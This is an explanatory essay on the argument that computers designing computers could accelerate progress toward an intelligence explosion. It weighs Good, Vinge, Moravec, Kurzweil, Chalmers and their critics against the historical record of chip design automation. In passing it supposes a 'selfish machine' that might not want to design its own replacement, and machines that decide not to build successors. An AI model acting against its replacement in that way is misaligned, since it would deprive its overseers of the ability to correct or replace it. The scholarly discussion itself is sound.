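# Computers designing computers as an argument for accelerating progress and an intelligence explosion

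## What is the argument from computers designing computers, and what would count as evidence for it?

The argument from computers designing computers is that progress in computing might speed up, perhaps without limit. Engineers design new chips with software that runs on the previous generation of chips. If better computers make design work quicker, each generation should arrive sooner than the last or bring a larger improvement, and machines may eventually improve themselves faster than people can follow.

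The idea that computers designing computers could accelerate progress is about as old as the practice. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected an "explosion" once people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI on its own* (2026) describes Ricursive Intelligence, a Californian company whose founders, the former Google researchers Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, want AI systems to improve the design of the chips they run on. Better chips would give better AI, which would design better chips. Investors had put US$335 million into the company by January 2026.

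In steps, the shared argument looks like this:

1. Computers do part of the work of designing computers.
2. A better computer does its part faster, or does more of it, so the next design comes sooner or turns out better.
3. Each generation therefore shortens the wait for the next, and progress accelerates.
4. If nothing slows the cycle, and machines take over the rest of the design work, progress runs away.

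The design loop is the feedback in which faster computers help design the next, even faster ones. An intelligence explosion, in Good's sense, is the rapid rise in machine ability that he expected once machines could design machines that were better than themselves.

Computers do design work, but using them to design better computers doesn't necessarily accelerate progress. Suppose a new computer halves the time designers need for a given job, but designing the next chip is twice as big a job. The next generation then takes as long as the last one did. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, meaning how much further improvement a given increase in research effort yields as a technology advances. If those returns fall quickly, using computers to design computers may only keep progress from slowing down.

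Four writers made versions of the argument well known, but they gave real design tools very different weight. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned from a hypothetical machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task, including machine design. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, based his forecast of superhuman intelligence on steady hardware improvement and mentioned design programs only as an early symptom. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, listed automated design steps among the developments behind a shrinking doubling time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, went furthest and treated computer-aided design as one instance of a general law that each stage of an evolutionary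 process supplies the tools for the next.

Good's argument could be sound even if design software had never sped anything up, and a long record of helpful design software would not prove it. Moravec and Kurzweil made a claim that is easier to refute, because they pointed to a trend that other people can measure.

### What design automation does

Design automation is software that does parts of chip and computer design, such as circuit synthesis, layout and checking. In the early 1960s, according to the trade journal EEJournal, an engineer drew a circuit in pencil on large sheets of vellum and a layout designer converted the drawing into a physical pattern. By 1966, according to the Computer History Museum's timeline entry *1966*, James Koford and his colleagues at IBM were entering circuits on graphical displays, while software checked them for errors and turned them into patterns for masks,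 the stencils chip makers use to print circuits onto silicon. Simulators such as SPICE, from the University of California at Berkeley, let engineers test a circuit before building it. But much of the work stayed manual. Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016) recall in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* that Intel's engineers in the 1970s did most of their design with pencil and paper and could simulate only a few hundred transistors at a time. For the 386 processor of 1985, Intel introduced logic synthesis, which turns a description of what a circuit should do into a network of logic gates, and automatic layout, which places the gates and routes the wires between them. Synthesis covered the control logic, while people still designed the blocks that needed the most care by hand. For the 486 of 1989, the team set out to automate the whole path from description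 to layout. By the mid-1990s, according to EEJournal (2006), software did almost all of the work of turning descriptions into layouts for most digital designs.

The computer's role was translation, since people still decided what the chip should do and how to organise it. In a talk on the website Edge, Kurzweil described designers who set some high-level parameters and leave twelve levels of intermediate design to the computer.

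### Moore's law and price-performance

Moore's law, the best-known trend in computing, is narrower than its popular use suggests. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a chip should hold to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past a certain number, too many chips come out faulty and the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, estimated that this number had been doubling about once a year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's entry *1965*, he based his projection on five data points, and in 1975 he slowed the expected pace to one doubling every two years.

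Moore's law thus describes only the number of components per chip. Price-performance is the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, for example calculations per second per $1,000, so it also reflects how fast the components switch, how well the computer's design uses them and what the customer pays. Moravec plotted the MIPS (millions of instructions per second) that $1,000 of computer provided from 1900 onwards. Kurzweil preferred a measure of this kind because it also captures advances in computer design, such as pipelining, in which a processor starts on one instruction before it has finished the last. Price-performance can also be calculated for machines without chips, as far back as the calculators of the 1890 US census.

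The two measures can grow at different rates without contradiction. Kurzweil described Moore's law as the number of transistors doubling every 24 months while the circuits also become twice as fast, which makes a fourfold gain in two years, or a doubling every year. The drawback of using a measure as broad as price-performance is that cheaper manufacturing, fiercer competition and a larger market all raise it, even without better design tools.

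Another measure is single-thread performance, which is how fast one processor core runs one sequence of instructions. A chip with many cores can do far more total work than its predecessor even if each core is barely faster, but a program whose steps must run in order benefits only from faster cores.

### Exponential growth and two faster kinds

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time and appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. In double-exponential growth, the exponential growth rate itself rises exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, but the quantity is still finite at any date. A growth equation has a finite-time singularity if its solution reaches infinity at a definite date. Since nothing physical can be infinite, the equation must stop being accurate before then.

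The table shows three invented quantities that start at 1 and at first double in about two years. The exponential one keeps doubling at that pace. In the double-exponential column, the growth rate itself doubles every ten years. In the last column, each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before (2 years, then 1.8, then 1.62), so infinitely many doublings would take exactly 20 years in total.

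| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 32 | 150 | 96 |
| 15 | 180 | 9,300 | 9,100 |
| 19 | 720 | 860,000 | 360 million |
| 20 | 1,000 | 3.3 million | infinite |
| 30 | 33,000 | 1.6 million billion | no value |

The two accelerating columns are almost equal at year 15, but at year 20 one of them is infinite. Real prices are scattered enough that nobody could tell from the first 15 years which curve they followed. A shrinking doubling time in the past is therefore poor evidence about how the acceleration ends. Kurzweil considered both curves in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He chose the double exponential, partly because it matched his data and partly because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter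 and energy.

The vocabulary in this literature is loose. Vinge, for instance, warned of "an exponential runaway", but computing had already grown at a steady exponential rate for decades without a runaway.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of the design loop tend to merge three claims. The growth claim is that computing has improved exponentially, the acceleration claim is that its doubling time has shrunk, and the causal claim is that the design loop shortened it. The growth claim can be true while the other two are false, and the doubling time can shrink for reasons unrelated to design software.

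A roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart over many doublings would support the growth claim, and a lasting downward bend would count against it. This is the easiest test to pass, but passing it is very weak evidence for a design loop, because a straight line is expected with a loop and might well appear without one. The simplest version of Kurzweil's own model, in which computing power adds to knowledge and knowledge adds to computing power, yields only what he calls a "regular Moore's Law". But the Computer History Museum calls Moore's projection a self-fulfilling prophecy, since technologists worked to meet it, and an industry that keeps to a timetable will produce a straight line whatever tools it uses.

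The claim that computing is accelerating requires doubling times that keep getting shorter on a single, specified measure. Moravec gave doubling times of two years after the war, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. Kurzweil gave three years for 1910 to 1950, two years up to 1966 and one year by 2001. A constant or lengthening doubling time would count against the claim, and so would an acceleration that disappears on a different measure. The doubling time for components per chip, for example, lengthened from one year to two in Moore's revision. Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards also assume a switch to a type of calculation that he reckoned was at least 100 times cheaper than the conventional kind, which by his estimate was worth about six years of progress.

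The causal claim is much harder to test. Evidence for it would be an acceleration that began when design tools spread, was strongest where the tools did most of the design work, and remained after controlling for spending and competition. The claim would be weaker if doubling times shrank before the tools existed, or failed to shrink once the tools spread.

There is some evidence of both unfavourable kinds. In Kurzweil's series, the doubling time falls from three years to two around 1950. Kurzweil says at Edge that engineers of that time designed computers with pencil on paper, and the Computer History Museum dates IBM's pioneering work on design automation to the late 1950s. Computers therefore cannot have shortened the doubling time then by helping to design computers. Kurzweil's broader idea, that every generation of technology equips the next, might still explain the change, but that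 is a different and much vaguer cause.

Transistor counts in Intel's processors did not grow faster when the company adopted automated design tools. The counts that Gelsinger and colleagues list imply a doubling time of about 1.9 years between 1971 and 1982 (2,300 transistors to 134,000) and about 2.4 years between 1982 and 1993 (134,000 to 3.1 million), when Intel adopted synthesis and automatic layout. Seven processors from one company are limited evidence, and transistor counts are not price-performance. But the change is in the wrong direction for the causal claim, and it fits the reasons that people at Intel gave at the time, which were about maintaining the pace. Albert Yu, who managed the microprocessor division, wanted a new processor every two years and thought that new tools were the only way to keep to that schedule. Major new designs had about four times as many transistors as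 their predecessors, and the company could not hire engineers at an exponential rate.

Design tools may have contributed a great deal just by keeping progress at its existing pace. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity* cites an estimate from the chip industry's technology roadmap that a chip for portable consumer devices, which cost about $40 million to design in 2011, would have cost $7.7 billion, or about 190 times as much, without the advances in design tools between 1993 and 2009. The larger figure is hypothetical, since companies would have built simpler chips rather than pay it. But if the estimate is roughly right, the growth of those years depended on the design loop. This doesn't show that the loop made growth accelerate, which Moravec and Kurzweil's argument requires.

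Moravec and Kurzweil also named causes other than better design tools. Moravec wrote that the industry had become more competitive and that companies had to beat the customary pace to grow. In Kurzweil's model, the second exponential, which shortens the doubling time, comes from rising spending on computing. To attribute the acceleration to design tools, one would have to find periods or products in which the tools improved but spending did not rise.

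Vinge wrote that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware curves might begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate such complex design work. This would have refuted his forecast, but it would also have been strong evidence that design automation matters, since progress would have stopped for lack of it.

None of the three claims extends to the runaway in step 4. The record up to the 1990s is of people using tools, while an intelligence explosion requires machines that do the whole job. If software does nine tenths of the design work and becomes infinitely fast, the tenth that people still do limits the total speed-up to a factor of ten. Evidence for a runaway would therefore have to show that the human share of the work is shrinking towards zero and that the machines' ability is growing faster than the difficulty of the next design.

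## How did I. J. Good get from a machine that designs machines to an explosion?

Good started by imagining a machine that does the whole job of designing its successor, which no design tool of his day came close to doing. He made the argument in print in 1959, 1962 and 1965, each time saying more specifically how capable the first such machine had to be.

### Three versions of the argument

Good first made the argument in two short paragraphs at the end of a lecture on the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to recognise shapes without precise programming. Good gave the lecture at IBM's research laboratory in December 1958, and IBM printed it the following June. He supposed that engineers had designed a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and had set it to design a better one. At that point, he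 wrote, an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

Good also expected the change to be sudden, because he thought a mechanical brain would probably not be much use until it was close to some critical size. Suppose a network needs a billion units to do any worthwhile design work. The first network to reach that size could start designing its successors, even though one with 500 million units would be only a laboratory curiosity. There would be only a very short period between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

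The critical size explains why useful machines might arrive suddenly, but not why they would keep improving. Good's explanation for continued improvement relied entirely on the machine's ability to design, which he asserted in 1959 with the word "clearly" but did not argue for.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described a route to the first machine. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms emerged only in about the last million, so he concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but increasing the cost by a further small percentage would give it the potential of the baby Newton or better. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger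 machine".

Good also considered that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. His solution was to let it improve itself instead, for example by growing. He thought machines would have an advantage over human committees because several machines could exchange information so closely that they acted as one, whereas committee members have to communicate through slow speech.

In a note to the 1962 essay, Good defined "explosive" as far faster than any science had developed before. He expected giant strides every month in fields such as medicine. This forecast doesn't require a finite-time singularity or even a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

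Good gave the best-known version of the argument in his 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, after which people would never need to invent anything again.

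Good was also answering B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, who had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth its cost. But he thought it fairly probable that if anyone could build one, doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent. As with the baby Newton, he assumed that the step from ordinary to extraordinary intelligence is cheap. If that step cost more than all the earlier ones together, people could have human-level machines for a long time without an explosion.

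### What Good used as evidence

Good gave his 1958 lecture at a company whose engineers were beginning to automate parts of computer design, but he argued from brains and electronics and didn't mention their work. He used an estimate of about five billion neurons in the human cortex, which counted against building an artificial brain soon. But he expected that within ten years electronic units would be small, cheap and perhaps a million times as fast as neurons. He also argued that evolution had been wasteful and blind, whereas people could select designs intelligently. These are reasons to think that people could build the first machine, but they don't show how much better the machine it designed would be.

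The 1962 essay comes closest to describing a record of computers speeding up their own development. Good wrote that better computers, and especially better programming techniques, were greatly accelerating work on artificial intelligence. Programmers could change a program in minutes instead of weeks, and he expected the work to expand exponentially for about eight years. This resembles the design loop, except that people were still writing the programs. Good used this acceleration to argue that intelligent machines were coming. He supported the explosion claim only by citing his IBM lecture and a 1951 volume of a statistical journal.

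Most of the 1965 paper concerns how brains might store and recall meaning. In the abstract, Good predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. He declined to guess what principles they would use. None of the paper's section headings refers to computer-aided design. In the famous passage, Good derived the explosion from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine and gave no example of one machine helping to design another.

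Without a record of that kind behind it, Good's claim is only as strong as its premises.

In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed success within the next 100 years, which he considered more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 for the whole scenario and estimated a high cost, because the cortex was then thought to have ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches through which a neuron receives signals). In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

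### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises. In his version, people will build a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. Soon afterwards there will be a machine more intelligent than any human, and soon after that, one that surpasses the most intelligent human by as much as that human surpasses a mouse. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, a far looser timetable than Good's.

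Each step holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to build others. The possible obstacles Chalmers listed included disasters, shortages of resources, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. He thought motives were the most likely obstacle, since people might decide not to build such machines, and the machines might decide not to build successors. Good had raised the last possibility in 1962 with his selfish machine, but letting a machine enlarge itself doesn't remove every motive for stopping.

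Good's own reasoning, which Chalmers set out as a mathematical induction, supports the last of the three steps. Suppose that the best human designers score 100 on some measure of design ability and that the best machine they can build scores 110. The machine is then 1.1 times as good a designer. If the quality of what a designer can build rises at least in proportion to ability, this machine can build one that scores at least 1.1 × 110, or 121. That machine can build one that scores at least 133, and so on.

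In symbols, let G(x) be the design ability of x, and let G′(x) be the highest design ability of any machine that x can build. The argument needs two premises:

1. People can build a better designer than themselves, so G′(people) is greater than G(people).
2. Whenever G rises by some factor from one designer to the next, G′ rises by at least the same factor.

If the first improvement is a factor of δ = G′(people)/G(people), then design ability after n generations is at least δⁿ times the human level. With δ = 1.1, it passes a hundred times the human level at the 49th generation. Chalmers pointed out that the premises therefore need to hold only for as many generations as it takes to get far beyond people, and only for one type of machine.

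The argument also works without any general notion of intelligence, since G could be a specific ability such as programming. But a rapid rise in programming ability would transform medicine or physics only if ability in those fields rose with it, or if better programmers could build machines that had that ability. Chalmers called the strength of these correlations an open question, though he expected enough of them to make an explosion interesting. Good avoided the question by defining his machine as better than people at everything, which makes the first machine harder to build.

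### Does the ability to design keep pace with the ability designed?

Chalmers calls the second premise the proportionality thesis and identifies it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. Good's definition doesn't imply it. An ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any person, so it can design a better machine than any person can. If the machine is itself the best that people could build, its successor will be better still, but that gives only one further step, of unknown size.

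Even this step depends on who built the first machine. Good compared his machine with "any man", but a project costing $100 million would employ a large team for years. A machine that is a better designer than any one engineer on the team may still be worse than the whole team. Good could have answered that there would soon be many such machines and that they would work together better than people do. This is plausible, but it requires copies to be affordable, which doesn't follow from the machine's intelligence.

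Proportionality could fail because of diminishing returns. Chalmers gives the example of a series in which the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on. If people score 100, the machines score 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 and so on. Every machine in this series can design a better one, as Good said, but the scores never rise beyond about 121.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012), the AI researcher Drew McDermott used shrinking improvements of this kind to argue that the induction was unsound. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that he had already excluded them by defining each machine in the sequence as more intelligent than its maker by at least a fixed minimum. A critic can still deny that the next such machine will exist, but Chalmers said that McDermott's formal point gave no reason to. McDermott also objected that no method of improving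 machines can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he needed an extendible method only to get from human-level machines to slightly better ones, for which a small extension is enough.

Chalmers is right that the conclusion follows if every step has a minimum size. But a definition can't guarantee that a machine meeting it will exist. McDermott's series shows that improvement can continue forever and still add up to a modest result, so the argument needs some other reason to expect a minimum step. Whether there is a minimum depends on the returns to research, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later studied as returns on "cognitive reinvestment".

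Chalmers argued only briefly for the proportionality thesis in his 2010 paper. He called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thought that a slightly more intelligent designer might make breakthroughs worth much more than the original difference in intelligence. His example was Alan Turing, whose advantage over an average person he considered small compared with the difference in what the two could design. But this example compares two people who face the same problem, while the thesis concerns a succession of designers, each of whom starts after the previous one has used up the easier improvements. Even if Turing was far more productive than an average person, his successors could still find each advance harder than the last.

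The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers acknowledged that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold gain adds the same amount. He therefore restricted the argument to scales that match people's ordinary sense of what counts as much more intelligent. Engineers can measure a processor's speed without facing this problem, but there is no agreed unit for the ability to design minds.

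In his 1959 lecture, Good defined learning as changing a procedure based on experience so that it tends to work better. He also described a second type of learning, which improves the method of making those changes. A machine could improve itself in this way without outside help, but only if it could recognise an improvement. Good didn't connect this further requirement with the explosion. He had a test for simple cases, in which the machine sorts points into clusters and a formula measures how well it has separated them, but he said such a test was not easy to provide for more general cases.

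A machine that designs machines has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It has to identify which of its proposed successors would be more intelligent. If it can do this only by building and educating each candidate, as Good expected people to educate the first machine, testing could take up most of each generation. A cleverer designer would waste less time on bad candidates but might still have to wait for the test results.

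### How quickly the generations would follow

The induction would be just as valid if each generation took a thousand years, so Chalmers had to add a separate premise to get his "soon after". He argued that machines above the human level would run on hardware much faster than brains, so the later steps would take less time than the step from people to the first such machine. Good had a similar reason in his millionfold advantage of electronic components over neurons. Faster thinking doesn't shorten everything, though, since a design also has to be manufactured and tested.

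Chalmers distinguishes this intelligence explosion from what he calls a speed explosion, in which intelligent machines design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next ones sooner. Either could happen without the other. Good's argument is about machines that become better designers, whereas the simplest design loop requires only faster machines.

The economist Robin Hanson made the opposite objection to McDermott's, that the conclusion was too weak to matter. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, and culture and economies develop as well, so intelligence might increase without limit anyway. Chalmers replied that three points a decade gives 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. He saw little reason to expect cultural and economic development to close that gap within centuries either. The claim therefore depends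 heavily on timing, because nobody would call a slow enough improvement an explosion.

### The doubts printed with the 1962 essay

Good was less certain in 1962 than the word "unquestionably" suggests. He thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he allowed that there might be one. In that case, people would have to be satisfied with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and for other work that needs a huge memory and only a little intelligence. These machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but without much inspiration by the standards of gifted people. The best hope of an explosion would then lie in specially bred human geniuses, who might find a way to remove the ceiling.

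Chalmers supported Good's view by arguing that evolution was unlikely to have stopped just short of the highest possible intelligence. This is a good argument against a ceiling at the human level, but a weaker one against a ceiling moderately above it, which would still prevent the enormous gap between people and machines that both writers had in mind.

Good also raised a doubt about size. He suggested in a note that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might have organisational problems it couldn't overcome and become "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can be too large. This would explain why people aren't much more intelligent, but he preferred other explanations, such as the difficulty of balancing a larger head. He also passed on R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments on artificial neural networks may be very misleading if the networks have too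 few components. Fairthorne compared this to the scale effect in mechanical engineering, where a model can behave differently from the full-sized machine.

The warning applies to Good's suggestion that a machine could improve itself by becoming larger. It also applies in the other direction, because a small network's poor performance would be equally unreliable evidence about a large one. Good's critical size is a favourable scale effect, but he had no measurements from which to predict whether large networks would suddenly become useful, become disorganised, or do first one and then the other.

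An editor of the volume added a note at the end of the essay, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make appreciable progress on them. Human scientists might even have an advantage in some fields, the editor added, because they could take clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, where decades of work by good scientists had produced no decisive progress. A simpler explanation for that lack of progress is that psychic phenomena don't exist.

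Good treated science as a set of problems that a sufficiently intelligent machine would solve quickly, including the problem of designing the next machine. But if that problem gets harder with each generation, the machines could keep getting more intelligent while each improvement takes longer than the last.

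## What did Vernor Vinge conclude from the steady improvement of hardware?

In 1993, Vinge concluded that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that progress would then become much faster. He based the date on the steady improvement of computer hardware, whereas Good, who had no trend to work from, had guessed when the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive. Vinge quoted Good's paragraph on such machines and thought it captured the essence of the runaway.

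Vinge first published the idea in January 1983, in an opinion piece for *Omni* magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He made the argument at greater length ten years later, in an essay he presented at a NASA symposium.

Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of superhuman intelligence, after which people's existing models of the future would stop working. This is different from a finite-time singularity in a growth equation. Vinge wrote in a 1998 reply to critics that he didn't claim anything would become infinite.

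### Four routes to greater-than-human intelligence

Vinge named four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Researchers might build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. Connections between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

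Vinge saw the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but he also wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. Those three aren't independent, since a halt in hardware progress would obstruct them all.

Vinge thought it probably foolish to expect human-level intelligence from a computer with less processing power than a brain. A weaker computer might run a human-level mind very slowly, but he called this far-fetched. He expected many false starts in writing the software, so he thought the first computer with human-level intelligence would need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain.

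He pointed to the growth of networks in connections, bandwidth, stored information and computer speed. He called the third route intelligence amplification and thought it was probably much easier than building an artificial mind, because people already have evolution's solutions to the hardest problems. He suggested that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

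Intelligence amplification makes the first step of Good's argument easier, because the superhuman designer can be an engineer with a computer instead of a machine working alone. But the engineer still thinks at the speed of neurons, which limits how quickly each new generation could follow the last.

### A steady curve up to the threshold

Vinge wrote that hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for several decades, citing Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making forecasts like Vinge's for thirty years, so Vinge also gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

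Vinge needed only steady exponential growth up to the threshold. He didn't need the doubling time to shrink, or computers to have caused their own improvement.

Vinge needed an estimate of how far computers still had to go, and experts disagreed widely. At a workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain's power. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

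The table shows when the largest computers would match a brain on the two minority views, starting from 1992 and assuming a constant doubling time.

| Shortfall in 1992 | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2002 | 2007 | 2012 |
| 10 billion times | 2025 | 2042 | 2058 |

Because hardware improves exponentially, errors in estimating the brain's computing power have a fairly small effect on the forecast. With a doubling time of 18 months, a tenfold error moves the date by only five years. But the forecast depends heavily on exponential growth continuing, especially if the larger estimate of the shortfall is right.

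Vinge's window also leaves little time for developing software. Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years for hardware to match the brain, counted from 1992, gives 2002 to 2032, almost the same period as Vinge's. But Vinge expected intelligent machines to need hardware well beyond the brain's level, so his dates should have been later than Moravec's.

In 1998, one of Vinge's critics, Alexander Chislenko, argued that people tend to pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is the most exciting current trend. Vinge agreed, but replied that hardware deserved special attention because powerful computation plausibly leads to superhuman intelligence. This is a good reason to care about hardware progress, but it doesn't make that progress more likely to continue.

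### Why progress would speed up after the threshold

Vinge expected progress to speed up once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it. He saw no reason why that progress wouldn't include creating still more intelligent minds, in even less time. This is close to Good's argument, but Vinge supported it with an analogy from evolution.

Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can imagine the result of an action and drop the idea if the result looks bad. Vinge wrote that this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He concluded that machines running such simulations much faster than brains would bring a change as large as the one that separated people from other animals.

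The analogy explains why foresight beats trial and error, but foresight is only as reliable as the model it uses. An engineer can simulate a circuit accurately because the behaviour of its parts is well known. Someone has to make and measure a new material before an engineer can do the same with it, and a faster simulator doesn't shorten that work.

The third stage had also partly begun by 1993, because engineers had been simulating circuits on computers for years. If faster simulation speeds up progress in general, some of the effect should have been visible by then.

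Robin Hanson, who organised the 1998 debate, raised a similar problem. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people, including Good and Moravec, to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, but not Good or Moravec. Vinge answered the comments, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, read the evolutionary analogy as a claim that faster processors, whether brains or computers, make progress faster. He objected that progress, by economic measures such as the growth of world output, had become much faster over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although brains ran no faster. Computer processors then became enormously faster during the twentieth century, but the rate of progress did not increase much. He added that even if the claim were true, Vinge would still have to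 show how strongly progress depends on processor speed.

In a 1998 exchange on the mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney suggested that there was a threshold. Primitive simulation tools might make little difference, and the world's computers might still be too weak to contribute much. He expected total computing power to exceed total human brainpower within a few decades, and problem-solving ability might then rise with it. Hanson replied that if computing power kept growing at its current rate, the doubling time would be perhaps two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

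A threshold is consistent with Vinge's view and would explain why progress did not accelerate in the twentieth century. But the history of design software would then not be evidence for runaway progress, because we couldn't infer from tools below the threshold what happens above it.

In his next message to the list, Vinge restated his position without addressing Hanson's two objections. He had already called the speed-up a "plausible side effect" of superhuman intelligence, basing this mostly on the analogy. Now he wrote that superhuman intelligence was plausible within years and that it would bring progress that people would find harder to understand. He also ranked the possible outcomes, putting a very abrupt transition first. Hanson complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions about timing but wasn't willing to elaborate on or defend them.

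Hanson found the nearest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth in an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. If computers as capable as people take over the research on faster computers and double computer speed in two years, they will then think twice as fast, so the next doubling will take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), at which point speed becomes infinite. In this calculation, steady improvement becomes a finite-time singularity once the researchers run on the hardware they are improving.

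Hanson objected that doubling times hadn't shrunk in proportion to the number of people working on computer hardware. If that number doubled the following year, he wouldn't expect the doubling time to halve. Speeding up researchers, unlike adding more of them, can also shorten steps that must happen in order. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the calculation as an illustration, and that nothing justified assuming the same doubling time forever.

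Another participant, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that computers were already helping to design computers. He doubted that anyone could build current chips without using their predecessors, at least not in two years. But he saw no reason why the next stage of this process should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

### Design tools and the levelling-off test

Vinge himself gave design tools a much smaller role. He predicted that, as a symptom of the approaching Singularity, automation would replace people in higher and higher-level jobs. He said that symbolic mathematics programs and "cad/cam" (software for computer-aided design and manufacturing) already freed people from most low-level drudgery. He didn't say that these tools were making computers improve faster.

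Design automation matters much more in the passage where Vinge considers how he might be wrong. He wrote that there might never be a Singularity if neurons were as powerful as the second minority at the workshop suspected, or if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose were right that machines cannot think as people do. In that case, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because of "our inability to automate the complexity of the design work" on which the trend depended.

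Vinge (1993) used plainer wording in *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of the essay that appeared in *Whole Earth Review* later that year. He blamed "our inability to automate the design work needed to support further hardware improvements". In both versions, he attributed the slowdown to design, not to the physics of chips. The world would have some very powerful hardware but no way to improve it further. Vinge thought people would probably regard this as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress.

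A larger shortfall wouldn't prevent a Singularity by itself, since steady hardware improvement would eventually make up even a factor of ten billion. For a Singularity not to happen, Vinge needed the improvement to stop, and he didn't explain why the power of neurons should affect the automation of chip design. He may have assumed that chips would soon become too complex to design without tools with something like human intelligence. If so, he thought design automation was necessary just to keep hardware improving at its usual pace.

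Part of the argument in this passage is testable because Vinge specified a measurable quantity, a period and a cause. The test would have been better if he had said which performance curve he meant. For example, processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, but mainly because faster chips would have overheated, which isn't the cause he named. Continued growth would also have given his forecast only limited support, since people might have excellent hardware and still fail to write intelligent software.

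Vinge came to take this last possibility more seriously. In his 1998 ranking, the second most likely outcome was that there would be no Singularity because people failed to manage the complexity of software. He described the problem with a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware's effectiveness:

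E = k log H

Here E is the effectiveness of the software, H that of the hardware, and k a constant. Under this law, if hardware doubles every two years, software improves by a fixed amount every two years. Raising hardware from a thousand to a million times some starting level would only double the effectiveness of software. Design tools that improved so slowly would soon fall behind chips whose complexity kept doubling. Vinge didn't claim the law was true, and he admitted he had no measure of software's effectiveness.

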